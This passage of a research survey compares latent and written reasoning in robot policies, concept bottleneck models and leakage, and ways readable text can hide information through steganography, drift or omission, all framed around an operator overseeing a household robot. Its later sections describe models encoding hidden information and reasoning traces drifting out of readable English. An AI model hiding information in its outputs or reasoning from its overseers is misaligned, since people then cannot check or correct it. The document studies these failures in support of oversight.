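Lei and Shan (2026), in *Think Less, Act Early*, describe AVA-VLA, which adjusts a latent state several times before acting. A small network estimates when further adjustment would stop helping, and the policy makes 2.3 adjustments on average. They tested it on LIBERO, the benchmark of simulated tabletop tasks that includes LIBERO-Goal.

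In *MPCoT*, Zhang and Shan (2026) developed a method that starts with four slightly different copies of a latent state, refines each one five times and blends the results. Their hardest simulated test was CALVIN, in which a policy receives five instructions in a row in an environment it did not train in.

In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy called LaRA-VLA on written reasoning, then gradually replaced the words with latent vectors until no text remained. They compared forms of reasoning on SimplerEnv, a simulated benchmark for policies trained on real robot data.

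| System and test | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVA-VLA on LIBERO | 91.2% at 92 ms | 78.8% at 143 ms | 98.3% at 144 ms |
| MPCoT on CALVIN, all five instructions | 72.9% at 24 ms | 88.4% at 135 ms | 89.4% at 38 ms |
| LaRA-VLA on SimplerEnv | 55.2% | 58.3% | 64.6%, or 68.8% with latent image prediction |

In the AVA-VLA comparison, which looks like the worst result for text, the written reasoning was cut short because Lei and Shan limited the time for writing to match AVA-VLA's speed. The truncated text did worse than no reasoning, so the result is better evidence about interrupting a policy partway through its reasoning than about reasoning in words. The benefit of latent reasoning is also uncertain. It is 7.1 points in this comparison, but only 2.5 points in another test, where AVA-VLA without its latent reasoning reached 95.8%. The paper also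 gives inconsistent timings for five latent adjustments, 312 and 156 milliseconds. Its headline claim of a sixfold speed-up uses CoT-VLA as the baseline, which Bai and colleagues classify as reasoning in predicted images, without text.

MPCoT reports much better results for text. Zhang and Shan did not train their text baseline on reasoning. They only prompted the policy to describe the situation and the next action, which took about 20 tokens. Even so, the text raised success by 15.5 points over acting directly, while MPCoT's latent reasoning raised it by 16.5. The text's main disadvantage was an extra delay of about a tenth of a second. Zhang and Shan did not match the two systems on both parameters and computation at once, and they trained with a single random seed, so the one-point difference means little.

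For LaRA-VLA, the fairest comparison is between written reasoning at 58.3% and latent reasoning without image prediction at 64.6%. SimplerEnv has four tasks with 24 attempts each, so these scores represent 56 and 62 successes, and chance could easily account for the difference. The difference in speed is much larger. LaRA-VLA took 135 milliseconds, compared with 4,434 for Embodied Chain-of-Thought and 7,513 for ThinkAct, another policy that writes long reasoning. Those two models have seven billion parameters to LaRA-VLA's four billion, but size alone would not explain a more than thirtyfold gap.

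These results show that latent reasoning saves a lot of time, but they are only weak evidence that it is more capable than complete written reasoning. The faster reasoning is also less readable, as Lei and Shan acknowledge, but they trained small networks to recover particular facts from AVA-VLA's latent state. These networks identified the state of the gripper with 96.2% accuracy and estimated the position of the hand to within 1.39 centimetres on average. An operator could use a display of such facts, but, like Somniloquy's vocabulary, it would cover only what its designers had thought of.

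### Learning to write without having to read

Training a robot's policy to predict a written trace can improve its performance, perhaps because its latent state learns to represent the scene and the task better. The finished text can also guide the robot's movement and, on long tasks, serve as a memory. Lu and colleagues asked whether the policy has to read its reasoning before it moves or if learning to write it is enough.

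They trained three versions of each policy. Write c for everything the policy knows before it reasons, including its instruction and camera images, r for the written reasoning and a for the action:

```
Explicit Reasoning   learns to write r     acts on π(a | c, r)
TacitVLA             learns to write r     acts on π(a | c)
No Reasoning         never learns r        acts on π(a | c)
```

Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA had the same training data, prompts and optimiser. The only difference was a mask that stopped TacitVLA's action component from reading the reasoning tokens. Comparing these two isolates the effect of reading the text, and comparing TacitVLA with No Reasoning shows what learning to write it adds. (On the memory tasks, No Reasoning also lacked the written memory.)

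| Test | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA | Delay, Explicit Reasoning | Delay, TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME, tasks that require counting | 79.0% | 86.7% | 89.5% | 220 ms | 127 ms |
| RMBench, long tasks that require memory | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 236–294 ms | 169–171 ms |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered tabletop tasks | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 495 ms | 147 ms |
| PhysicalAI-AV, simulated driving score | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 269 ms | 127 ms |

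TacitVLA did about as well as Explicit Reasoning on all four tests and responded faster. Lu and colleagues conclude that learning to generate the reasoning is enough. They argue that the policy writes the reasoning using only its input, so reading it gives the action component extra computation but no new information.

Memory is an exception, because there the text contains something that the policy can no longer see. In one RMBench task, the robot has to press a button a certain number of times, and the count exists only in a written ledger of completed subtasks. The two policies with a ledger succeeded about 74% of the time, and the one without it succeeded 7.7% of the time. TacitVLA also reads this ledger, but it writes each new entry while the arm is already moving. Its delay is therefore

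time to choose the action + max(0, time to write − time spent moving)

In the counting tasks, writing an entry took 93 milliseconds and the movement lasted 800, so writing added no delay.

In the driving tests, TacitVLA matched Explicit Reasoning's overall score but did slightly worse on safety. Explicit Reasoning had an at-fault collision rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% for TacitVLA and 6.9% for No Reasoning. It also drove 1.01 kilometres per collision or departure from the road, compared with 0.87 for the other two. With 441 scenes, the 1.2-point gap between Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA is about five scenes per run, which is too few to establish that reading the text prevents collisions, but it is still a reason not to treat equal scores as equal safety.

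TacitVLA's results suggest that developers can train a policy on written reasoning, stop generating that reasoning in the finished machine and keep nearly all the benefit. This is discouraging for oversight, because developers then have little performance reason to make a policy's driving or grasping depend on text it writes. TacitVLA doesn't generate the reasoning on tasks that don't need memory, so the operator has nothing to read.

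The policy could still write its reasoning while it moves, which Lu and colleagues suggest for safety-critical uses such as driving but leave to future work. The text would then report a movement the machine had already chosen, so the wine robot's owner might read "crossing the new carpet" when the wheels were already on it. The ledger might give her more control, since later decisions depend on it. If the robot wrongly recorded that it had delivered the wine, she could in principle correct the entry, although the study did not test such edits.

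The study also measured the value of text that nobody had corrected. Text that a policy writes from its own observations adds no information, but a person's correction does. If the owner knows that the carpet stains easily and the robot has no evidence of this, her sentence adds information missing from c. Explicit Reasoning could receive that sentence as part of its trace, while TacitVLA would need it as a new instruction or a ledger entry. The results therefore show only that leaving out readable reasoning does little harm when nobody uses it as a control, not that it is useless for that purpose.

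### Latent plans with words on request

Huang, Man and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-ThinkAct*, propose a compromise in which the policy plans in latent vectors that a separate network can put into words. Training works as follows:

1. A teacher model writes several reasoning traces for the same scene. The traces earn rewards according to how well they plan the movement, and the program keeps the best and the worst.
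2. A student model receives the same scene and produces six latent vectors, where the teacher would write about 250 tokens.
3. A small language model, the verbalizer, reads the six vectors. Training pushes the student towards vectors from which the verbalizer would be more likely to produce the best trace than the worst one.
4. The student also learns to predict five points along the robot's path. The component that moves the robot uses the latent values behind those points.

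Six vectors can replace 250 tokens of text partly because they can hold more information. If each vector had 1,024 numbers at 16 bits, the six could hold over 98,000 bits, while the 250 tokens could hold at most 3,740.

Fast-ThinkAct is about seven times faster than a ThinkAct model of the same size. On RoboTwin2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, it succeeded 65.7% of the time in the easy setting and 26.4% in the hard one, compared with 62.4% and 24.7% for ThinkAct. Making the plans describable also seems to have helped the robot reason. Without the verbalizer's part of the training, the average score on three tests of reasoning about physical tasks fell from 52.8 to 48.5.

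After training, the verbalizer is optional, so a developer could run it constantly, when the operator asks, or never. In one example about whether a robot had picked up a glass, the verbalizer's account included the sentence "The glass lifts smoothly without tipping or slipping", which is the kind of report the wine robot's owner would want.

Huang and colleagues warn that the verbalizer sometimes produces plausible but inaccurate descriptions. They add that these errors do not affect the robot's actions, because the verbalizer is used only for interpretation. For an operator, this is the main problem, because the robot's success rate could not reveal a false sentence about the glass.

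The design has a second gap between words and movement. The verbalizer reads the six planning vectors, but the motors receive values from a later stage that predicts the path and has access to the camera image as well as the vectors. Even a perfect description of the vectors could therefore omit something from the image that the robot used to choose its path. Huang and colleagues suggest training the verbalizer to tie its words more closely to the scene, which could reduce false statements but would not close this gap.

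### Where written reasoning does help

In *ARC*, Puthumanaillam, Sun and colleagues (2026) make the strongest recent case for written reasoning. They agree that ordinary traces often do little. When they trained π0.5 on two earlier formats, one based on Embodied Chain-of-Thought and one that named the current subtask, the action component attended strongly to the image and weakly to the text. They argue that this is because plans and lists of objects are usually predictable from what the robot already sees.

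They therefore changed the content of the traces. Each one covers the relevant facts, why they matter now, what will follow from them, what the robot should change, which movement will achieve that, what to avoid and how far the task has progressed. A vision-language model wrote these traces for about 75,000 existing robot demonstrations. For the wine robot, a trace might record that it chose the hallway because the raised edge of the carpet could cause a jolt and spill the wine. This is much closer to what the owner needs than "carry the glass to the living room".

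Better content was not enough to make π0.5 use the text. With correct traces alone, its movements changed little when a trace contradicted them. Puthumanaillam and colleagues then replaced about 5% of the training traces with ones that contradicted the demonstrated movement. They added a penalty when the policy made nearly the same movement anyway:

penalty = max(0, m − d)²

Here d is the average difference between the policy's movement and the demonstrated one, and m is the smallest difference that avoids a penalty. If m is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the penalty is 0.16, and it falls to zero once d reaches 0.5. The policy can't avoid the penalty by relying on the image alone, because the same image also appears with correct traces. However, the penalty only trains the policy to move differently when the text is different. It does not reward the movement that the new text describes, so the policy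 can learn to respond to the text without fully following it. The larger Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, from NVIDIA, already responded to contradictory traces, and the penalty did not measurably improve it.

On RoboLab-Reasoning-50, a set of simulated tasks that require reasoning, success rose by 46.8 percentage points for π0.5 and 50.0 for Cosmos3-Nano-Policy. On real robots, π0.5 gained 82.2 points on reasoning and long tasks, so the original policy succeeded at most 17.8% of the time. The adapted policies were better at following vague instructions, working out missing steps and recovering from mistakes.

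It is hard to tell how much of this comes from reading the text, because these figures compare the adapted models with the originals and so combine the effects of further training, learning to reason and acting on the reasoning. Hiding the traces from the action component, as Lu and colleagues did, would separate these effects. The two studies may also conflict less than they seem to, since extra computation could matter little on the tasks Lu and colleagues chose and a great deal on tasks with vague instructions or many missing steps. Unlike ordinary traces, those in ARC also came with training designed to make a policy depend on them.

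*Thinking in Text and Images* reports that on long tasks, policies without a plan often drift, for example by picking the wrong object or starting a later step too early, and that plans in text and images made this less common. In MPCoT's baseline, about 20 tokens of unpractised reasoning also helped a good deal when the robot had five instructions to complete.

### What developers may choose

NVIDIA researchers are working both on models that reason in text and on models that don't. Alpamayo writes its reasoning before it drives, and ARC, which NVIDIA developed with several universities, trains robots to rely more on such text. Fast-ThinkAct, also from NVIDIA, replaces the text with latent vectors. TacitVLA, most of whose developers work at NVIDIA, learned its driving policy from 3.8 million driving events with explanations in Alpamayo's style, but it can drive without generating any explanation.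 Physical Intelligence has also run π0.5 with its written subtasks switched off. These are research results, and the companies may choose differently for their products.

The driving scores show why developers face pressure to drop the text. On the scenes that Lu and colleagues used, Alpamayo-R1 scored 55.0%, while TacitVLA scored 52.5% with less than half the parameters and half as many cameras. A carmaker with limited computing power on board would have good reason to prefer the smaller model, and would save another 142 milliseconds per decision by not having it generate text.

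## Concept bottleneck models: a fixed list of named facts instead of free text

A network writes a sentence one token at a time, but it can output a whole list of yes-or-no facts in one pass. In a concept bottleneck model, a concept predictor gives a value to each named concept on such a list, and a decision stage chooses an answer or an action from those values alone. The wine robot's list might include "the glass is full", "there is new carpet on the short route" and "the hallway is clear". The owner would know beforehand which facts the robot can report. If the design works as intended, she would also know that nothing outside the list affected the route.

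### From a list to a decision

Write o for the observation, ĉ for the predicted concept values and a for the action. The concept predictor is a function g and the decision stage a function f:

```
o → ĉ = g(o) → a = f(ĉ)
```

This is a strict bottleneck with a list in place of the text.

The idea goes back to at least 2009, and Koh and colleagues first studied it systematically in 2020. They introduced three ways of training these models, which *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes. All three need examples labelled with the true concept values, c, as well as the right decision, y.

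- In independent training, the predictor learns to get the concepts right, and the decision stage learns separately from the true values. The two meet only when the model is finished.
- In sequential training, the predictor learns first. The decision stage then learns from its predictions, so it can adapt to the predictor's habits and mistakes.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising λ · (concept error) + (decision error). The weight λ sets how much the concepts matter. At λ = 0 the names impose nothing and the model is an ordinary network.

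A person can correct the finished model by replacing a concept's value, and the decision stage then runs again. If the robot has "the glass is full" as false but its owner can see wine up to the rim, she changes the value to true and the robot plans its route again. This is awkward in models that store each concept as an unbounded number, because complete certainty would be infinite. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) describes the usual workaround of inserting a value near the top or bottom of the range the model normally produces.

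Labels are the main practical obstacle. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) points out that a list of m concepts multiplies the cost of labelling by m. Of the 123 papers it reviewed, 72 used the same collection of bird photographs, and each of the ten most popular datasets had some defect, such as missing or subjective labels. A longer list also makes mistakes more likely. If a decision is right only when all m concepts are right, and each is independently wrong with probability ε, the chance of a mistake is 1 − (1 − ε)^m. With 27 concepts and a 1% error rate, the chance is 24%.

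Skirzyński and colleagues also note that the same design now controls software agents. A developer writes a rule and a fixed set of questions, which serve as the concepts. A language model answers the questions, and the rule uses the answers to determine whether the agent may take its next action.

### Named facts in agents that act

In *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, Grupen (2023) trained teams of agents to act on concepts about themselves, their teammates and their surroundings. Overwriting a concept and measuring the change in the team's performance shows which agents depend on it. If an agent does just as well with false information about its teammate, the two are not coordinating. In a game of capture the flag, one agent played worse only when Grupen altered its concepts about the opposing attacker and its own flag, which identified it as the defender. Its partner, the attacker,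 depended on concepts about both opponents and both flags. The method could also identify a lazy agent that was leaving the work to others.

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots for Atari video games. A SCoBot decides in several steps:

```
screen → objects and their properties → relations between objects → action
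```

The properties include position and size, and the relations include distance and speed. A small neural network learns to play from these values. A program then copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree, a series of threshold tests that a person can follow. In a skiing game, for example, one branch sends the skier right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away in a given direction.

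In Pong, where two paddles hit a ball back and forth, the SCoBot played well, but its decision tree hardly used information about the ball. It moved its paddle according to the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's. Delfosse and colleagues then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a short delay. Over 100,000 frames, the correlation between the paddle's height and the ball's was 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

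To check this, they hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. The SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play, and so did the scores of ordinary neural networks trained on the same game, which had evidently also learned to rely on that paddle. Nobody had noticed this in the ordinary networks because researchers had inspected them with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a decision. The maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which seemed a sensible basis for playing Pong.

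Deleting the opponent from the list of objects and retraining the agent fixed the problem. The new agent could play whether the opponent was visible or hidden. In the normal game it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the change and 16.4 for an ordinary network.

A household robot could pick up a similar habit. If the dog in every training house had been taught to keep off new carpets, the robot might learn to choose its route by where the dog was. Its routes would look considerate until it worked in a house without a dog. An owner might catch the problem if she could read "dog on the short route: no" and see that this value decided the route. She could also remove the dog from the list, but that would work only if the dog's position wasn't hidden in another concept's value.

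Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots did at least as well as ordinary networks across nine games. This is roughly right, although in a boxing game the version with a hand-pruned list scored 69.0 against the network's 90.3. The comparison also favoured the SCoBots because they received object positions from the game's memory, while the networks had to work from the screen. When the experimenters added detection errors, agents that used the same concepts without a decision tree still coped in all but one game. The list also does not suit some games, such as Ms. Pac-Man, where the agent has to find its way through a maze but the list of objects and distances leaves out the walls.

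Named concepts also made it easy to write new goals. In one game, a kangaroo is supposed to rescue her child, but agents stayed on the bottom floor punching monkeys because that earned more points. An added reward for getting closer to the child fixed this. But in the skiing game, an agent rewarded for being close to the flags learned to stop between them, so Delfosse and colleagues had to add another reward for speed.

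### Concepts without names

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) doesn't need labels because it derives its concepts from the agent. An agent first learns to play Go on a 7×7 board. *Prism* then sorts the agent's latent states into 64 clusters and trains a new policy to play using only the number of the current cluster. That number carries at most six bits, so the bottleneck is very narrow.

Pravetz replaced the cluster number in each of 500 positions with five alternatives in turn, and the chosen move changed in 69.4% of the 2,500 cases. Some effect was guaranteed because the policy receives only this number, so the figure is best read as a measure of how often the policy chooses different moves for different clusters.

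A second experiment replaced the policy's move with a random legal one whenever a particular cluster came up:

| Cluster | Share of positions | Win rate without its moves |
|---|---|---|
| None replaced | – | 100% |
| C16 | 15.4% | 51.8% |
| C47 | 33.0% | 90.6% |

The most common cluster mattered much less than one that appeared half as often, so an operator can't use frequency to decide which concepts to watch.

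The bottleneck did not measurably lower the win rate in Go, where the policy won 99.1% of its games and the original agent won 98.5%. But the similar win rates are weak evidence of what the clusters leave out, because the opponent was easy to exploit. Another agent in the same study put every position into a single cluster, so its policy had no information about the board, and it still won 98% of its games.

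Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a moving paddle, was a harder test. The original agent earned 15.1 points per life and the bottleneck policy earned 0.3, the same as random play. Pravetz explains that the right move depends on the ball's speed and direction, which the clusters did not capture. A robot carrying a full glass also has to account for speed and direction.

The clusters also have no names, so an operator can find out that C16 is important without learning what it is about. Repeating the sorting from a different random start gives noticeably different clusters. Pravetz suggests adding language descriptions later, which would again raise the question of whether the descriptions are faithful.

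### How a concept's value can carry something else

A true answer to "is the glass full?" carries at most one bit of information, but concept predictors usually output a probability instead. A probability stored in 8 bits can take 256 values, and about half of those count as "yes", so a "yes" can carry about seven extra bits. The decision stage can learn to use the difference between 0.91 and 0.93 for something unrelated to the glass, which is called leakage.

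Parisini and colleagues define it by comparing a predicted concept with the true one. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about the right decision, in bits, and let I be the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. For concept i,

leakage = max( 0, I(ĉ_i; y) / H(y) − I(c_i; y) / H(y) )

Leakage is above zero when the predicted value reveals more about the decision than the true value does.

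Suppose the wine robot's list contains only "the glass is full". The robot should take the hallway when the glass is full and the carpet is new, and the short route otherwise. Each condition holds on half of all trips, independently of the other, so the hallway is right a quarter of the time and H(y) is 0.81 bits. Knowing whether the glass is full provides only 0.31 of those bits, because when it is full, the two routes are still equally likely to be right.

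Now suppose that joint training has produced these values:

| Situation | "The glass is full" | Right route |
|---|---|---|
| Glass not full | 0.05 | Short route |
| Glass full, old carpet | 0.91 | Short route |
| Glass full, new carpet | 0.93 | Hallway |

Every predicted value is on the correct side of 0.5, so the concept is 100% accurate. The decision stage will always be right if it learns to take the hallway when the value is above 0.92. The predicted value contains all 0.81 bits, so the leakage is 0.81/0.81 − 0.31/0.81, or about 0.62.

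The owner reads "glass full: 93%" and doesn't know that the last digit is about her carpet. Correcting the value doesn't help her either. If the robot wrongly outputs 0.05 for a full glass, changing it to 0.91 will send the robot across the new carpet, while changing it to 0.95 will send it down the hallway whatever the carpet is like.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different measure. They ask how much the predicted concepts add once the true ones are known:

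I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

In the example this is 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 bits. This measure treats the list as a whole, while Parisini and colleagues' score can show which concept leaks. They also score leakage between concepts, as when the value for "the glass is full" reveals more about "the hallway is clear" than the facts themselves would. All of these quantities must be estimated from data. Makonnen and colleagues' estimates mostly moved in the right direction on artificial data, but a few were negative, which is impossible for a real amount of information.

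Ordinary accuracy scores do not detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both got every concept and every final answer right. The researchers then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true values. One model was as accurate as a decision stage trained on true values from the start, but the other, trained with a lower λ, was 67 percentage points less accurate than that baseline. An operator who corrected the second model's concepts would therefore have made its final answers much less accurate.

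Getting concept labels from vision-language models instead of people is cheaper, but it doesn't solve the problem. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) examined models built this way and found that the labels could differ considerably from an expert's. Accurate concepts also did not always score well on other measures, including leakage. Debole and colleagues illustrate the danger with a classifier of celebrity photographs in which the value for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the classifier predict that the person is male.

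### What it costs to stop the leak

The simplest remedy is to round every value to yes or no. In the example, 0.91 and 0.93 both become 1, so the decision stage can no longer distinguish the carpets and can choose the right route on at most 75% of trips. However, the owner can now see the rule and pick the mistake she prefers. The rule "Always take the hallway when carrying a full glass" wastes time on a quarter of trips but never puts the new carpet at risk.

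Rounding works best with independent training. Makonnen and colleagues note that yes-or-no values can still leak, though less than probabilities. For instance, a decision stage that learns from predictions might use a pattern in the predictor's mistakes. Parisini and colleagues call a model "hard" only if it uses rounded values and its two parts are trained separately, and they measured leakage close to zero in such models.

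Almudévar and colleagues add a penalty to joint training. They argue that the usual training requires each value to contain its concept but never forbids it to contain anything else. In the extreme, a single value could encode the entire image and still satisfy the requirement. Their penalty pulls each stored value z towards a fixed target that depends only on the true concept:

penalty = γ · (z − 3)² if the concept is true, and γ · (z + 3)² if it is false

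Full glasses on old and new carpets now have the same target, so the penalty discourages giving them different values. The method also adds random noise to each value, which tends to obscure small differences. A larger γ makes the penalty stricter.

They measured how much unlisted information got through by leaving some features of each image off the list and checking how much the concept values reduced uncertainty about those features, beyond what the true concepts would explain. The table compares an ordinary concept bottleneck model with one trained under the strictest penalty.

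| Task | Uncertainty removed, ordinary | Uncertainty removed, penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes of objects (MPI3D) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes of objects (Shapes3D) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Everyday images (CIFAR-10) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animal species | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

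In the two shape tasks, the listed concepts predicted the answer poorly. The ordinary models were still nearly perfect, so most of their accuracy must have come from information the concepts were not supposed to carry. Almudévar and colleagues therefore don't regard the drop in accuracy as a failure of their method. This seems right for oversight, because a score of 25% at least makes it obvious that the list is inadequate. On CIFAR-10, though, the strictest penalty lowered accuracy by three points and removed hardly any of the leakage, so the method is not yet reliable for natural images.

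### The dispute over incomplete lists

Models tend to leak more when the list lacks something the decision needs. Parisini and colleagues removed a substantial share of the concepts from several datasets, and the models trained on the shorter lists leaked more in 14 of 15 comparisons. They recommend testing the list before building the model, by training a decision stage on the true concept values and measuring its accuracy. On the bird photographs, accuracy in this test fell from 100% with the full list to 83.6% with the shortened one. They conclude that a task is unsuitable for this approach if no decision stage is accurate enough and nobody can supply more concepts.

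Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) replies in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that this would rule out most real tasks, because nobody can list every relevant concept in advance, let alone label them all. A model limited to an incomplete list will be inaccurate, and people will not adopt it. The paper therefore argues for "benign" leakage, in which the model keeps information that the decision needs and the list lacks, but keeps it separate from the part of each concept that a person changes when making a correction.

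In a modified form of training, the program replaces all the concept values with the true ones, has the decision stage answer, and penalises any remaining errors. This encourages the model to store information the concepts lack where corrections will not erase it, and to respond properly to the corrected concepts.

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the idea on bird species with a list of only 22 concepts, using two models. The first used independent training and had almost no leakage. The second added 500 numbers with no assigned meaning to the 22 concepts and was trained with the new penalty.

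| | 22 concepts only | 22 concepts and 500 unnamed numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Quality of concept predictions (100 is perfect) | 93.9 | 93.7 |

The larger model also gained more from corrections. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the most weight in each model's decision. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two copies of the smaller model trained from different random starts. Without the new penalty, they shared only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why anyone would call one of these models interpretable and not the other.

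The experiment refutes the claim that leakage always spoils corrections. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting several concepts could increase an ordinary model's errors, and the new training seems to prevent this. But the overlap in the top five weights is weaker evidence than it looks, because 500 small influences can together outweigh five large ones. The 22 concept predictions are no better than the smaller model's, so the 26 points of extra accuracy must come largely from the unnamed numbers, which are a bypass in the terms used for robots.

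How much this matters depends on what the operator wants from the list. If she wants to correct a bird classifier's mistakes, a partial explanation and a working correction are useful, and the more accurate model is the better choice. If she wants to be sure that some fact did not affect a decision, the list has to include everything the decision depends on. Delfosse and colleagues could stop their Pong agent from following the opponent's paddle by deleting one item from its list, because the agent had no unnamed numbers. If it had also had 500 unnamed numbers, training could have encoded the opponent's position in them. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts are a legitimate worry but sets them aside as a problem of neural networks in general.

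Earlier evidence also shows how much a model can bypass its list of concepts. Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and others introduced in 2022, represent each concept as a long vector instead of a single number. Parisini and colleagues report that such a model identified bird species with essentially the same accuracy after its developers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so it was mostly relying on something other than the list.

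For the wine robot, benign leakage would at least be better than hidden leakage. Cunningham's "free bits" follow the same reasoning, since an operator who knows where the unnamed information is can limit its size or switch it off and see what changes. But if the list omits carpets, the owner still reads only about the glass, while the robot uses the unnamed numbers to choose its route.

### Replacing the list with a caption

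Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, get around the incomplete list by not having one. Their system classifies images in four steps:

1. A vision-language model, which the researchers do not train any further, writes several captions of the image, usually five. Its instructions ask for visible details such as colour, shape and texture.
2. A program deletes the names of the categories, so that a caption can't simply give away the answer.
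3. A separate language model receives the captions, without the image, and scores each category.
4. The system averages the scores over the captions and picks the highest.

This is a strict language bottleneck, but it is used to recognise images, not to control a machine. Cagliyan and colleagues call it free of leakage by construction. The classifier can't influence how the captions are written, so training never rewards the captioner for encoding extra information in them. This removes the main cause of leakage in joint training. However, the classifier may still interpret the words differently from a human reader, and free text can carry hidden information in other ways.

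The captions reduce accuracy less than one might expect. On bird species the system reached 76.9%. Five models that used lists of concepts scored between 58.6% and 70.1%, and two others with stronger image networks scored 84.3% and 86.7%. The system beat all the list-based models on food, with 93.7%, but did worse than all of them on flowers, where it scored 84.2% and they scored at least 94.4%. These systems use different image networks, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the captions.

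After training, a program finds the phrases that matter most to each category by deleting them from captions and measuring how far the category's score drops. Cagliyan and colleagues used these phrases to test whether editing a caption changes the answer. For the 20 categories that the system most often got wrong, they added the correct category's top phrase to each caption and reran the same classifier.

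| Images | Original captions | With one added phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 60.6% | 72.8% |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-100) | 62.3% | 75.2% |
| Birds | 41.7% | 55.5% |

A single phrase raised accuracy by 12 to 14 points, so changing the captions can improve the classifier's answers. But the experimenters already knew the right answer and chose the phrase that the classifier associates with it most strongly. A person describing the bird by looking at it might well choose a less effective phrase. Even with the best available hint, the system misidentified nearly half of these birds.

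One advantage of a list over a caption is that the robot has to give a value for every item each time. If the wine robot's list includes new carpets, its owner can always check the value it gives for them. If a caption describes the doorway and the furniture but not a new carpet, she cannot tell whether the captioner missed the carpet or left it out in favor of other details.

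## Hidden, shifted and missing information in readable text

Readable text can mislead by omitting information, as when a caption leaves out the new carpet. It can also carry hidden information or use a familiar word in a new sense. An operator may not notice any of these failures when the sentences seem ordinary and relevant.

In steganography, text carries information beyond its ordinary meaning. Cunningham's imagined agent encoded its grip strength in the number of adjectives it used. Its owner would read a description of the kitchen, while the decoder would also recover the grip strength. The same failure is called leakage when the value of a named concept carries the extra information.

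In drift, words slowly change meaning during training. Suppose the wine robot at first writes "the way is clear" only when the floor is bare. On most training trips it carries nothing, so carpet edges do no harm, and it comes to write the phrase in carpeted rooms too, while the owner still takes it to mean a bare floor.

Omission occurs when the text leaves out the thought that decided the action. For example, the robot writes "taking the wine to the living room" when it has already chosen to cross the carpet because that route is eight seconds shorter. The statement is true, but the owner can't tell from it which route the robot chose or why.

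### Why no intention is needed

None of this requires a machine that wants to deceive anyone. Suppose a robot writes text z and then acts, and training maximises

J = expected task reward − c · (length of z)

where c is the cost of each token. Nothing in J refers to what z means to a person. If some quirk of wording happens to help the next stage choose a better grip, training strengthens the quirk. The stage that writes "clear" and the stage that reads it can shift its meaning together without changing J, so nothing pulls the word back. And if the reason for a route is already available from the camera image, writing it down costs tokens and earns no reward.

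An early demonstration came from images. CycleGAN, a method from 2017, learns to turn one kind of picture into another without matched pairs to learn from. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017), studied a version for aerial photographs and street maps. One network, G, turned a photograph x into a map, and another, F, turned the map back into a photograph. Part of the training minimised the difference between the two photographs:

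‖F(G(x)) − x‖

A street map doesn't show what is on a roof, yet the photographs that F rebuilt from the maps included such details, like dark dots on a roof that looked plain grey on the map. G had stored these details in the map as a faint pattern that people could not see. The designers wanted maps, but this part of the training rewarded any picture from which F could recover the photograph. Cunningham's notes and natural language autoencoders have the same structure, with text in place of the map.

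In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019), Lee, Cho and Kiela trained one agent to translate French into English and another to translate that English into German. Both first learned from human translations. Further training rewarded only the quality of the German, and the intermediate English drifted away from ordinary English. Penalizing English to which a language model assigned low probability helped preserve the grammar. Results were best when the English also had to match a photograph of the scene it described. A robot's camera images could similarly keep the meaning of its words from drifting, but only for things a camera can show, which excludes predictions such as "the glass will probably spill".

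Something similar seems to happen in the reasoning traces of large language models. *人类，越来越难理解AI* ("Humans find AI harder and harder to understand"; Techno 之王, 2026) recounts the observations of Bronson Schoen, who reads such traces for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. During training, words such as "craft", "vantage" and "illusions" became much more common than they are in ordinary English. Schoen estimates, from experience rather than a controlled measurement, that these words kept roughly their English meaning a third of the time and were too vague to interpret the rest of the time. Some of the new uses can be worked out. "Craft" often marked the switch from solving a problem to composing the answer for the user, but "illusions" could turn up in the middle of a mathematics problem with no visible connection to it. Schoen thinks this happened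 because nothing in training pushed the traces to stay in standard English.

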